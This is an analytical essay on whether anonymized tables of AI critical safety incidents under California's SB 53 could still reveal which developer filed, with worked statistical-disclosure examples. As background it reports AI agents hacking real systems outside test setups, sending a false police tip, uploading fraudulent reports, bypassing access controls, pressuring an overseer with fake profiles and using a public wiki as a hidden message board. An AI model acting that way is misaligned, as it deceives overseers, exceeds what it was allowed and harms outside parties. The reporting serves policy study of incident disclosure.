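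If OES chose to hide only whether a firm had filed, one filer among six firms would easily satisfy the rule. But because A files more often, the observer in the example already gives it a 43% chance of being the filer, compared with 17% if all six firms were equally likely. *A-COMPASS* describes a related weakness of k-anonymity, the background knowledge attack, in which someone uses outside information to narrow down the possible values.

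A later rule, t-closeness, requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be similar to the distribution in the whole table. According to *On the Complexity of t-Closeness Anonymization and Related Problems* (2013), it is a response to attackers who partly know the overall distribution. In a table with thousands of patients, it prevents any one group from revealing much more than the overall figures do. It gives almost no protection to six developers in a single group, because the group is the whole table and the two distributions are identical. OES could publish that all six had filed, or that none had, and still satisfy the rule.

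## What outside information gives the filer away?

Some of the facts an observer needs are already public, and many came from the developers themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved. It added six in mid-September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and by October 16 its disclosures page had 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, though the earliest was in January and the latest on October 6. OpenAI often didn't discover them until months later.

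Anthropic published two sets of incidents. The first covered four break-ins, three disclosed on July 30 and the fourth in September. In each, a Claude model was supposed to attack a fictional target in a cybersecurity exercise, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, and it attacked real systems instead. Anthropic named three of the models and described the other only as an internal research model. The second set, published on October 9, covered less severe "unintended" actions, such as submitting forms on real websites.

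Meta and Google confirmed break-ins too. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Matching a row to an event

Suppose OES published a row for each incident, giving its kind, its date and the developer's answer on whether it involved internal use. Three of the public cases might look like this:

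| Public event | Developer | Date in 2026 | Nearest kind under SB 53 | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sends police a false tip about a homicide | Anthropic | July 18 | Loss of control | Probably yes |
| Agents hack their own developer's infrastructure | OpenAI | July 19 | Deception | Probably yes |
| A model that grades other models tries to upload fraudulent reports | OpenAI | October 6 | Deception | Probably yes |

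The details come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Shepparton News and Forlini. The last two columns are guesses, because SB 53 does not define internal use and none of the three events clearly qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Exact dates would distinguish a row that points to Anthropic from one that points to OpenAI, even though the two are only one day apart. If OES gave only the month, a July row could match either company, but the kind of incident would still help identify the filer. An October row for a deception incident would be easy to match even without the day.

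The internal-use answer doesn't distinguish between these three events. It might distinguish between two incidents involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but that would not protect Anthropic, because both involve its model. In Anthropic's own evaluation, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing a software project, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, which has questioned Anthropic about its incidents.

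The delay between an incident and its discovery can reveal as much about the filer as a date can. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. If the incident had been reportable, Anthropic would have had until October 13 to file, so a table sorted by filing date might mislead some readers by putting a July incident in October. But if OES also published the average time from incident to discovery, and the category contained only this incident, the average would be exactly 72 days. OpenAI had a case with a similar delay, in which a model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 and the company found out in September. Knowing both the delay and the month would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

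Descriptions of incidents are even riskier. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI didn't name the website, but there can't be many that hold such data. If OES paraphrased a developer's "short and plain statement" and left in one detail like that, removing the company's name would do very little to hide who filed the report.

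### How sure can a match be?

A company that publishes an incident has not necessarily reported it under SB 53. Companies disclose far more incidents than the law requires them to report, and California decided that even the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI labels two of its June cases "critical", which resembles SB 53's term "critical safety incident" but is the company's own rating.

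Even so, a match can turn an unlikely filing into a likely one. Suppose an observer thinks there is only a 10% chance that OpenAI reported the October 6 case to OES. The observer also expects an average of 0.1 other filings that fit the description "deception, October, internal use", following a Poisson distribution. OES then publishes a count of one for that description. Either OpenAI reported the case and nobody filed anything else that fits, or OpenAI didn't report it and there was exactly one other filing. The probability that the public case is the one in the table is:

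0.1e^-0.1 / (0.1e^-0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1e^-0.1) = 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%

OpenAI could also have submitted the other filing. If it accounts for 30% of such filings, the probability that it is the filer rises to 67%.

The result depends heavily on how many reportable incidents never become public. If the observer expected one other matching filing instead of 0.1, the probability that the public case was the one in the table would stay at 10%. A lot of misbehavior goes unpublicized. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But these include failed attempts and tests meant to provoke bad behavior, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Very few would qualify under SB 53, so they do much less to hide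 the filer than their number suggests.

### Victims, courts, investors and insiders

Developers don't control everything that becomes public. Deception could easily stay inside a company. But the other kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, and events that kill or injure people tend to produce police reports, news coverage and lawsuits.

A victim can publish a date that the developer left out, and SB 53's confidentiality rules for filings don't prevent it. Anthropic's October report mentioned the false police tip but gave few details about the government agencies affected. A State Department official said that one of the 20 visa applications dated from May and the rest from August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

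**Courts and prosecutors.** California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that the state had sued the company. A complaint names the defendant and usually describes what happened and when. A court might also order a company to hand over its own copy of an OES filing, because the Public Records Act exemption covers only requests to the government. A judge could keep the document sealed, however.

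**Investors.** Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026. Once a US listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to investors, it generally has four business days to disclose the incident's nature, scope and timing. Theft of model weights could well qualify, and investors might then learn of it before OES did. The rule covers the company's own systems and data, so it probably wouldn't apply if a Claude model broke into someone else's computers. An incident that is material for Anthropic might not be for a company as large as Google's parent, so securities filings expose some developers more than others.

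**Employees and the press.** An employee who worked on an incident could recognize it from even a very vague row. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Employees without protection may be more cautious, though they can still talk to reporters anonymously, as Mills's sources did. Journalists also find incidents that companies keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

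Public databases make this information easier to search. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), names OpenAI and two companies its agents breached, Hugging Face and Modal. An observer could compare an OES table with such a database in an afternoon.

### What does the reader learn from a match?

If an event is already public under the company's name, matching it to a row in a table reveals only that the company reported it as a critical safety incident, and perhaps why. That could still matter a great deal in court. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. The row is much less informative than the report, but a plaintiff's lawyer would learn from it that there is a report to ask for.

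The row might also contradict the company's public account. In July, Anthropic described its first three break-ins as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless. If a company publicly blamed a misconfigured test for an incident, but the matching row listed it as deception, readers would learn that the company had given the state a more worrying account than it gave the public.

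If an incident isn't public, an observer can't match its row to a known event and has to rely on filing rates and whatever the row rules out. The filer is harder to identify but has more to lose, because readers would learn both that the incident happened and whose model was involved. The filer may also not stay anonymous for long, because journalists who cover AI can infer from an unmatched row that one of a few companies has an undisclosed incident.

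### How denials expose the silent firm

Those journalists can then ask each company whether it filed. SB 53 doesn't appear to stop a developer from discussing its own filings, so companies that filed nothing can say so.

Suppose that F, the least likely filer of the six firms in the earlier example, sent in the only report. F starts with a 3% probability of being the filer. If A, B and C truthfully deny filing, that probability rises to 20%. If D and E truthfully deny it too, F must be the filer, although neither F nor OES has revealed anything.

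Economists call this kind of process unraveling. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both described it in 1981. In a simple version, sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, while buyers know only that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers would pay a silent seller for average quality, 50, so every seller above 50 reveals its quality. The remaining sellers average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to reveal its quality, and buyers treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

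Firms that filed no incident reports have the most to gain from saying so. A firm that filed one might speak next, to avoid suspicion that it filed more. Suppose there are six firms and the published total is three reports. If four firms deny filing any and a fifth admits to one, the sixth must have filed two.

The argument holds only if each firm knows what information it could disclose, and readers know that it knows. Firms must also lose nothing by speaking, and readers must be able to trust what firms say and be suspicious of silence. Trust may be the easiest condition to meet. Readers can't check a firm's denial against OES's files, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A false denial might violate that rule, and a listed company could also face claims from its shareholders.

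The cost of disclosure is a bigger obstacle to unraveling. In the example with sellers, suppose that revealing quality costs 10. A seller of quality 20 would net 10 by revealing it, which equals the average quality of the sellers below it. Everyone below 20 stays silent, so the unraveling stops at 20. Robert Verrecchia analyzed this kind of cost in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

For a developer, the main drawback of a denial is probably that it makes later silence suspicious. If a company denies filing in 2027 but refuses to comment in 2028, it has more or less admitted to filing in 2028. Its lawyers might therefore advise it never to comment, even in years when it filed nothing. They would also worry about incidents the company hasn't found yet. OpenAI learned only in August or September of three incidents from June, so a statement in July that it knew of every serious incident that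 spring would have been wrong.

Ambiguous definitions make denials harder to interpret. A company can state as a fact that it filed no report, but to say it had no "critical safety incident" it must make a legal judgment. Federal guidance, as Hoefer describes it, uses a different category, the control incident, which includes events that affect nobody outside the developer. A company could have had a control incident but nothing it had to report in California. After the wiki episode, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). A cautious company might stay silent because it isn't sure what it would be denying.

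Timing adds a smaller ambiguity, because a company that filed in December may not know whether OES reviewed its incident in time for the table. But the company would know that it had filed, and a journalist could ask about that instead.

Unraveling, in which other firms' denials expose the filer, seems most likely when the total is one and the incident sounds alarming, because every other firm then has a strong reason to deny involvement. If even one innocent company has a firm policy of not commenting, readers can't be certain who filed the report, but they can still confidently settle on the wrong company.

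### When the wrong firm gets the blame

Suppose again that F filed the only report, and that B, C, D and E deny filing while A refuses to comment as a matter of policy. Only A and F remain as possible filers. Because A normally files 15 times as often as F, the observer now correctly calculates a 94% chance that A is the filer, even though A filed nothing.

A has no good way to clear its name. It can abandon its policy and deny filing, but that exposes F and makes A's silence suspicious in future years. It has no document that proves it didn't file. OES could confirm A's denial, but that would identify F, and if OES regularly corrected wrong guesses, journalists could find any filer by elimination. F could end the confusion by coming forward, but it has little reason to.

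The companies that disclose the most are probably the most likely to be wrongly blamed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. That imbalance probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their models behave. But an observer who matched OES's rows against those cases would usually attribute them to Anthropic, and never to Google or Meta.

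A public incident that only superficially resembles the reported one can also mislead readers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that came to light through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run Anthropic models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any model weights, but if OES listed one incident of unauthorized access to weights that spring, many readers would think of this episode first.

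If observers wrongly guess that a company filed a report, it could lose customers, face lawsuits or, if it is listed, see its share price fall. Wrong guesses could also make developers less willing to publish incidents voluntarily, since each published incident gives observers another event to match to the statistics. OES can't prevent this harm merely by ensuring that nobody can be certain who filed, because observers can still guess.

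## Which tests tell an agency that a figure is unsafe to publish?

Statistical agencies test each cell in a business table before publishing the table. If a cell fails, they can withhold it, merge it with others or alter the number. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) sets out the main tests for US federal agencies, and the committee has since revised it as an online toolkit. The European handbook also sets out the main tests, and covers business figures in its chapter *Magnitude tabular data*.

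Both manuals distinguish frequency tables, which count units such as the factories in a county, from magnitude tables, which add up something each unit reports, such as the factories' sales. If OES wants to protect firms as well as incidents, it should try the tests for magnitude tables.

Suppose three firms reported six, two and one incidents in a year, and OES publishes only the total of nine. In the formulas below, X is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ the second largest, and so on.

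### A minimum number of contributors

The simplest test treats a cell as unsafe if fewer than a minimum number of firms, usually three, contributed to it. If there is one contributor, the total is that firm's own figure. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's, like the two mining companies in the handbook. If there are three, the same subtraction gives a firm only the sum of the other two figures.

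The 6-2-1 cell passes this test, but it would fail at the US agencies that require five contributors.

An agency might want a higher minimum if it expects firms to pool what they know. If three firms might do this, the minimum has to be five, so that at least two remain outside the pool. *Magnitude tabular data* advises against going above three in most cases, because an agency rarely knows how big the pool is. It gives the example of a cell of 100 firms, 99 of which are listed companies that publish their figures. Anyone could subtract the published figures from the total to get the last firm's figure, so a strictly safe minimum would be 101.

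That objection is fair for an agency with thousands of cells, but weaker for OES, which has only a few firms to consider and can read what each has disclosed. If the second and third firms had publicized their incidents, and readers knew that OES had counted them, anyone could subtract those three incidents from the total of nine.

Agencies also have to decide what counts as one firm. The UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for government statisticians, *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), applies the minimum to groups of companies under common ownership. Under that approach, if a parent company and its AI subsidiary each filed a report, OES would count them as one contributor.

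### The dominance rule

A minimum takes no account of size. A cell with three contributors passes even if one of them filed 98 of 100 incidents, which makes the total a close estimate of that firm's own. The dominance rule, also called the (n,k) rule, deals with this by treating a cell as unsafe if its n largest contributors account for more than k% of the total:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X

In the 6-2-1 cell, the largest firm has 67% of the incidents and the top two have 89%. The UK guidance gives (1,60), (1,75) and (2,90) as example parameters. The cell fails (1,60), passes (1,75) and narrowly passes (2,90).

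A dominance rule that considers only the largest firm can miss a risk of disclosure. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a cell with a total of 100,000, in which the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest firm contributed half the total, so the cell passes a (1,90) test. But the second firm can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

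### The p% rule

The p% rule is based on that subtraction. The second-largest firm knows X and x₂. No firm can file a negative number of incidents, so the largest firm filed at most X − x₂. This limit is too high by X − x₂ − x₁, which is whatever the smaller firms filed. The cell is unsafe if that error is less than p% of the largest firm's figure:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

In the 6-2-1 cell, the second firm subtracts its own two incidents from the total of nine and concludes that no other firm filed more than seven. The largest firm filed six, so this upper limit is too high by one incident, or 17%. The cell passes at p = 10, which requires an error of at least 0.6 incidents, but fails at p = 20, which requires at least 1.2.

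An agency needs to check only this pair of firms. When one contributor estimates another's figure this way, the estimate is too high by the total that the remaining contributors filed. That error is smallest, as a percentage of the figure being estimated, when the second-largest firm estimates the largest firm's figure. Here the third firm can work out only that the largest filed at most eight, which is 33% too high. The largest firm can work out that the second filed at most three, which is 50% too high, and an outsider who knows only the total can work out that the largest filed at most nine, also 50% too high.

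If a cell has only two contributors, there are no smaller firms, so the error is zero. Zero is less than any positive percentage of x₁, so the cell fails whatever p the agency chooses. A cell with one contributor fails for the same reason. A cell therefore needs at least three contributors to pass the p% rule.

Three firms are not enough if two of them pool their figures. If the second and third firms in the example had the same lawyer, the lawyer could subtract their three reports from the total of nine and learn that the largest firm filed exactly six. The manuals give a version of the rule for this case that subtracts the contributions of everyone in the pool.

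A (2,k) dominance rule also takes the second firm's knowledge into account, and an agency can roughly match it to a p% rule by setting k to 100 × 100/(100 + p). For p = 10, k is about 91. But suppose the second firm had filed five incidents instead of two. Subtracting its five from the new total of 12 would still leave seven, so its error would still be 17% and the cell would still pass at p = 10. The top two firms would now have 92% of the incidents, though, so the cell would fail the matching dominance test even though the second firm could estimate the largest firm's figure no better than before. The European handbook calls this overprotection and recommends the p% rule. *Methods for Tabular Data*, the technical chapter of the US report, also prefers it.

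### What if rivals already know something?

The p% rule assumes that firms know very little about one another. *Methods for Tabular Data* expresses this as an assumption that each firm can estimate another's figure only to within 100%. The pq rule lets an agency assume more. If the second firm can estimate the smaller firms' combined filings to within q%, it can correct for them, and its error about the largest firm is at most q% of those filings. The cell is unsafe if:

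X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/q) × x₁

Only the ratio of p to q matters. Setting q to 100 gives the ordinary p% rule. Setting p to 10 and q to 50 is equivalent to a p% rule at 20, and the 6-2-1 cell fails that test.

For AI developers, q could be far lower than 50. If the third firm has published its one incident and the second firm recognizes it in the total, the second firm knows the smaller filings exactly. It can then subtract that incident and its own two from the total, so the cell is unsafe at any value of p.

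The table shows how much the verdict on the same nine incidents depends on the test.

| Test | Value in the 6-2-1 cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | 3 | Pass |
| At least 5 contributors | 3 | Fail |
| Largest firm has no more than 60% | 67% | Fail |
| Largest firm has no more than 75% | 67% | Pass |
| Top two have no more than 90% | 89% | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 10 | 17% error | Pass |
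| p% rule, p = 20 | 17% error | Fail |
| pq rule, p = 10, q = 50 | 8% error | Fail |

### Percentages of very small numbers

According to the UK guidance, agencies typically set p between 5% and 25%, with higher values for more sensitive data. The choice matters less for incidents than for turnover, because firms file whole numbers of incidents. If the largest firm filed six, an estimate of its count can only be off by 0%, 17%, 33% and so on, so setting p at 5% or 15% gives the same result.

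If the largest firm filed four or fewer incidents, one incident from a third firm creates an error of at least 25%. Every cell with three contributors would then pass at any p in the usual range. OES's first counts will probably be this small, so the p% rule would add nothing to a rule requiring at least three contributors.

A 17% error also protects a developer's incident count less than it protects a company's turnover. If rivals can estimate a company's turnover only to within 17%, the company has probably kept something commercially useful from them. But a developer that had six serious incidents has hidden very little if its rivals conclude that it had at most seven.

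Both manuals advise agencies to keep the parameters secret. In an example from *Methods for Tabular Data*, an agency withholds a total, but readers can work out from other figures that it lies between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency protects totals to within exactly 20% either way, they can infer that the total is 100. But if OES kept its parameters secret, legislators wouldn't know how strict its test was, so they couldn't judge how it had interpreted "anonymized".

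European foreign trade statistics use a looser test, because the standard tests would require agencies to withhold a very large part of such detailed tables. Under the looser test, a cell is unsafe only if the company that contributes most to it has asked for protection and accounts for more than a set share of the total. A developer that had already publicized all its incidents might see no reason to ask.

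### Why a cell can pass and still expose a filer

All of these tests except the contributor minimum measure how closely someone could estimate a firm's figure. None of the tests measures how easily readers could tell that the firm contributed at all. In fact, *Magnitude tabular data* says the dominance and p% rules make sense only if intruders can identify the largest contributors.

This is reasonable for ordinary business statistics. The public knows which supermarkets operate in a country and that all of them have sales, so only the amount each one sells is secret. With incident reports, the fact that a firm filed at all may be secret.

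The US report says that revealing an identity in a table is generally not a disclosure unless it leads to confidential information about whoever is identified. *Methods for Tabular Data* adds that statisticians generally don't consider counts of businesses sensitive, because so much about businesses is already public. *Frequency tables* also rates identification alone as a fairly low risk, but notes that several agencies guard against it because it tends to lead to other kinds of disclosure. Identifying a firm in an OES table would immediately reveal something confidential, because the table includes only firms that reported a serious incident.

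The 6-2-1 cell passes the p% rule at p = 10, but in the earlier six-firm example, an outsider who saw a total of nine would be more than 99% sure that Firm A had filed. If all six firms had instead filed one incident each, any firm's estimate of another's count would be 400% too high, so the cell would easily pass the p% rule. Yet if OES also published the number of contributors, readers would know that all six had filed, as in a homogeneity attack.

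Requiring a minimum number of contributors could even make a published total more revealing. If OES announced that it published totals only when at least three firms had contributed, readers could infer from any non-zero total that at least three of the six had filed. With a minimum of five, they could infer that at least five had. Raising the minimum helps in a population of thousands, but with only six firms, it means that any published total implicates more of them.

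UK law comes closer to protecting the fact of filing. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 forbids reports that disclose how many returns the government received about the production of any article, if there were fewer than five. The main reason, according to the UK guidance, is that an exact number of respondents makes it easier to work out what each one reported. If OES said that the nine incidents came from three developers, the second firm would know that the third had filed at least one. It could then lower its upper limit for the largest firm's count from seven to six, the true figure, although it couldn't rule out four or five.

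In its advice on household surveys, the Government Analysis Function also says that merely learning that someone is in a sample can be sensitive if the survey covers a sensitive group. Developers that have reported critical safety incidents are arguably such a group.

### Could OES borrow the rules for health data?

Health agencies worry much more about whether readers can recognize someone in a table, so their rules might seem a better model. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) explains that CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, bars researchers who use its data from publishing any cell with a value from 1 to 10, though zeros are allowed. They also can't publish figures from which readers could calculate such a value. For example, if one table shows 200 patients with diabetes and another shows that 4% of them have stage III cancer, readers can work out that eight patients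 have both.

California's health departments use a similar threshold. *Data De-Identification Guidelines (DDG)* (Aggarwal, 2025) requires a closer look at any table in which a cell represents fewer than 11 people or the underlying population is below 20,000. Zeros can usually stay, on the grounds that nobody can identify a non-event. The guidelines recommend scoring the risk with points based on population size and how specific the variables are (CalHHS, *Assessing Potential Risk*). If a table scores more than 12, the department must mask some of the data or document why the risk is acceptable.

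OES isn't part of the health agency that issued these guidelines. A table about companies would also skip the statistical checks because it contains no personal characteristics, unless it described people a model had harmed. The scoring system would fit such a table poorly anyway. A single event in all of California in one year scores only 2: 7 points for a count below 11, minus 5 for a population above two million.

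If the population is six developers, the lowest population band applies, which adds 7 points instead of subtracting 5. This raises the score to 14, over the limit. But a count of at least three takes off 3 points, so three incidents among six developers would score 11 and pass. The lowest band covers every population up to 4,000, so a population of six adds the same number of points as one of 4,000.

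A minimum cell size of 11 protects patients because many other people could be in the cell. If 11 people in a town of 20,000 have a disease, a given resident has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being one of them. But if one of six developers filed a report, each has a 1 in 6 chance of being the one that filed it, before a reader considers any other evidence.

Copying the California threshold of 11 would not solve this. That threshold counts people, so the equivalent for OES would be 11 firms. SB 53 probably covers only five to ten firms, so OES could never publish a total above zero. Requiring 11 incidents would not help either, because one firm could have filed them all.

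Readers also know far more about AI developers than about strangers in a health table. According to the UK guidance, people who think they have identified a business are often right, because so much information about businesses is public.

Even in health data, the standard rules work poorly for rare events, such as a case of hemophilia or a plane crash. Aggarwal warns that it is hard to withhold such a count without leaving readers able to recover it from other public information, and advises experts to judge these cases individually. All critical safety incidents are rare events, so OES would have to make that judgment for its whole table.

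## Do suppression, rounding and random noise protect a handful of firms?

When OES judges a figure unsafe, it can withhold the figure, make it less precise, add random noise to it or merge it with other figures. Statistical agencies use all these methods on large business tables. When only about six firms could have filed, the methods tend either to leave the filer nearly as exposed as before or to remove most of what the public would have learned.

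### Hiding cells

Suppose OES reviewed 11 incidents in a year, none of them in the catastrophic harm category, and sorted them by kind and by whether they involved internal use:

| Kind | Internal use | External use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deception | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 11 |

OES hides the two cells that contain a 1, because each of those incidents must have come from a single firm. Withholding a cell because it is unsafe in itself is called primary suppression. It achieves nothing here because readers can recover both numbers by subtraction. Four loss-of-control incidents minus the three external incidents leaves one, and five deception incidents minus the four internal incidents leaves one.

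OES therefore also has to withhold some safe cells, which is called complementary suppression. Anyone can fill a single gap in a row or column by subtraction, so each gap needs a second gap in its row and another in its column. The smallest solution hides all four cells in the last two rows.

Let x be the number of internal loss-of-control incidents. The row and column totals then fix the other three hidden cells at 4 − x external loss-of-control incidents, 5 − x internal deception incidents and x external deception incidents. No cell can be negative, so x can be any whole number from 0 to 4, and five tables fit what OES has published. The counts of one are fairly well hidden, but OES has suppressed four of its six interior cells to hide them.

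Readers can still learn some information. The number of internal deception incidents is 5 − x, so they know there was at least one. If they also know that OES hides cells only to protect a count of one, they can rule out x = 0 and x = 2, because those tables contain no ones. They can then conclude that at least one internal loss-of-control incident occurred.

A filer may be able to infer much more. If one firm filed all five deception incidents, it already knows that four were internal and one was external, and can use the column totals to fill in the other two gaps.

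A stricter test would let OES publish even less of the table. If OES required three contributors, the count of two external weight thefts and the total for weight theft would both fail. OES would then have to hide another row total so that readers couldn't work out the weight theft total, and it might publish little more than the column totals and the overall count.

Even then, the overall count of 11 would make readers almost certain that Firm A, the most frequent filer in the earlier six-firm example, had filed something. OES could withhold that count too, but readers could learn from its absence. In one version of the example, the six firms together file one report every ten years. Before OES publishes anything, there is a 4% chance that A filed in a given year. If readers know that OES publishes zeros but withholds any total with only one or two contributors, a missing total raises that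 chance to 44%, about the same as the 43% from a published total of one.

### How linear programming finds the limits

Readers can work out the possible values by hand in a table with four gaps, but with thousands of gaps they need linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under a set of linear equations and inequalities.

To work out the value of one hidden cell, a reader treats every hidden cell as an unknown. Each published total gives an equation, such as "the two loss-of-control cells add up to 4", and each unknown must be at least zero. The reader then uses a computer to find the smallest and largest values of the target cell that satisfy all these conditions. If the two values match, the reader has recovered the cell exactly. Otherwise, the cell could lie anywhere from the smallest value to the largest, and subtraction alone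 can't narrow that range.

Agencies commonly run the same calculation on their own tables before publication and hide more cells if a range is too narrow. Dandekar (2007) pointed out in *Statistical disclosure control of sensitive tabular data by complementary cell suppression* that these audits have limits. One weakness is that the range doesn't show which of its values are likely. A reader who believes that models mostly deceive their developers during internal use would expect x in the example to be small, even though the audit gives a range of 0 to 4.

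### How well can researchers recover suppressed business data?

The US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns lists employment by county and industry. *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020) found that the Bureau suppressed 55% to 70% of the most detailed cells, depending on the year. But the Bureau still gave a range for each hidden cell, such as 0 to 19 employees, and published many totals that the cells had to match, since counties add up to states, states to the nation, and narrow industries to broader ones.

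Sometimes these totals are enough to recover a suppressed cell. In 2010, Autauga County in Alabama had 33 employees in agriculture and forestry, of whom 27 worked in one branch. The Bureau had suppressed the figure for the only other branch, but subtraction gives 6. Because the Bureau had also altered the two published figures by up to 2%, the true figure lies between 4.7 and 7.3, which is still a far narrower range than the official 0 to 19.

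Eckert and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole country with a linear program that had 5 to 7 million unknowns. Many solutions satisfied all the totals, so they selected the one whose estimates were closest to the midpoints of the official ranges. Processing each year of data took about 20 minutes on a Yale computing cluster.

The result is a complete set of estimates, but it doesn't prove that the hidden figures are recoverable. Eckert and colleagues warn that their estimates may not be the true values, which they didn't have for comparison. They compared their estimates with another research group's, and for most years the correlation across county cells was above 99.5%. But both groups relied on the same ranges and totals, so they could agree and both be wrong. Most of the estimates also sit at the midpoint of the official range, which suggests that the totals often added little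 information beyond the range itself.

*Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality* (Holan, Toth and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence on accuracy, using another data set. It tested 11 real series from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes. A business's payroll usually changes slowly from one quarter to the next, so the paper's model estimated a gradually drifting level for each series. It then filled in the hidden figures with values that fitted both that level and the published totals. Many of the estimates were within 1% of the true figure.

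The Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses about 60% of the 3.6 million figures in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages to protect confidentiality, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025). The method is designed to stop only a weak attacker, who can add and subtract but has no outside information. States can publish their own figures from the same data, and Webb and colleagues note that someone could combine one state's release with the federal tables to undo the protection of a different state.

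OES's table would be harder to attack in one way, because serious incidents don't follow a smooth trend and there is no earlier report to compare it with. But attackers would have much better outside information, including the developers' own published incident lists. They would also need much less precision than someone estimating a payroll to within 1%, which takes a good model, because knowing only that a hidden cell isn't zero may be enough to expose a filer.

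Since the 2017 data, the Census Bureau has made recovery harder by leaving out cells with fewer than three establishments instead of marking them as suppressed. Readers can't tell a hidden cell from an empty one, and Eckert and colleagues could not apply their method without changing it. OES could likewise leave out any kind of incident with fewer than three contributors, including kinds with none. But SB 53 names only four kinds, so readers would know which rows were missing. If OES also published the overall total, readers could subtract the visible rows to find how many incidents the missing rows contained.

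### Rounding

Rounding keeps every cell in the table but makes it less precise. If OES rounds to the nearest multiple of five, counts of 0 to 2 become 0, counts of 3 to 7 become 5, and counts of 8 to 12 become 10. The example table becomes:

| Kind | Internal use | External use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Deception | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

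Both counts of one are now zero, and a reader who knows the rounding rule can't tell whether those incidents happened. But the count of two weight thefts is also now zero. SB 53 counts a weight theft only if someone died or was injured, so a legislator who missed the footnote would believe there had been no thefts involving death or injury, when there had been two.

The rounded table happens to add up, but many don't, and the mismatch can reveal what the rounding was meant to hide. Suppose two kinds of incident each occurred twice. OES would print 0 for each kind but 5 for their total of four. A reader could then work out that both kinds occurred, because each can have at most two incidents and together they must have at least three. OES could avoid this by adding up the rounded cells to get the total, but it would then report no incidents in a year that had four.

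Some agencies round at random instead. A count of 2 becomes 0 with 60% probability and 5 with 40% probability, so the average is still 2. A printed 0 could stand for anything from 0 to 4, which hides more. But OES would have to round each figure once and reuse the result. If it rounded the same count afresh in several documents, readers could average the results and get close to the true figure.

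Rounding can also reduce the number of cells that need to be suppressed. Suppose OES hides only the two ones, prints the other four interior cells exactly and rounds all the totals to the nearest five. The number of internal loss-of-control incidents could then be anywhere from 0 to 3, and the number of external deception incidents from 0 to 2. OES has protected the same two cells by hiding two cells instead of four. However, Kirkendall, Lu and colleagues (2001) warn in *Disclosure Auditing in Rounded Tables* that an audit may ignore the rounding, in which case the agency can withhold more than it needs to. In this example, such an audit would classify both ones as exposed, which could lead OES to hide two more cells unnecessarily.

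The combination produces a table whose figures don't add up. The row for weight theft would show 0 internal incidents, 2 external ones and a total of 0.

### Bands that include zero

A band, such as "0 to 4", has much the same effect as rounding but is harder to misread. US companies use bands to report how many secret national security requests they receive. These include national security letters, in which the FBI demands customer records, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Until 2014 the government classified even a company's totals. It relaxed the rule after Edward Snowden's leaks, when several companies wanted to correct what they saw as false impressions of how much they cooperated. Congress put reporting in bands into law in 2015.

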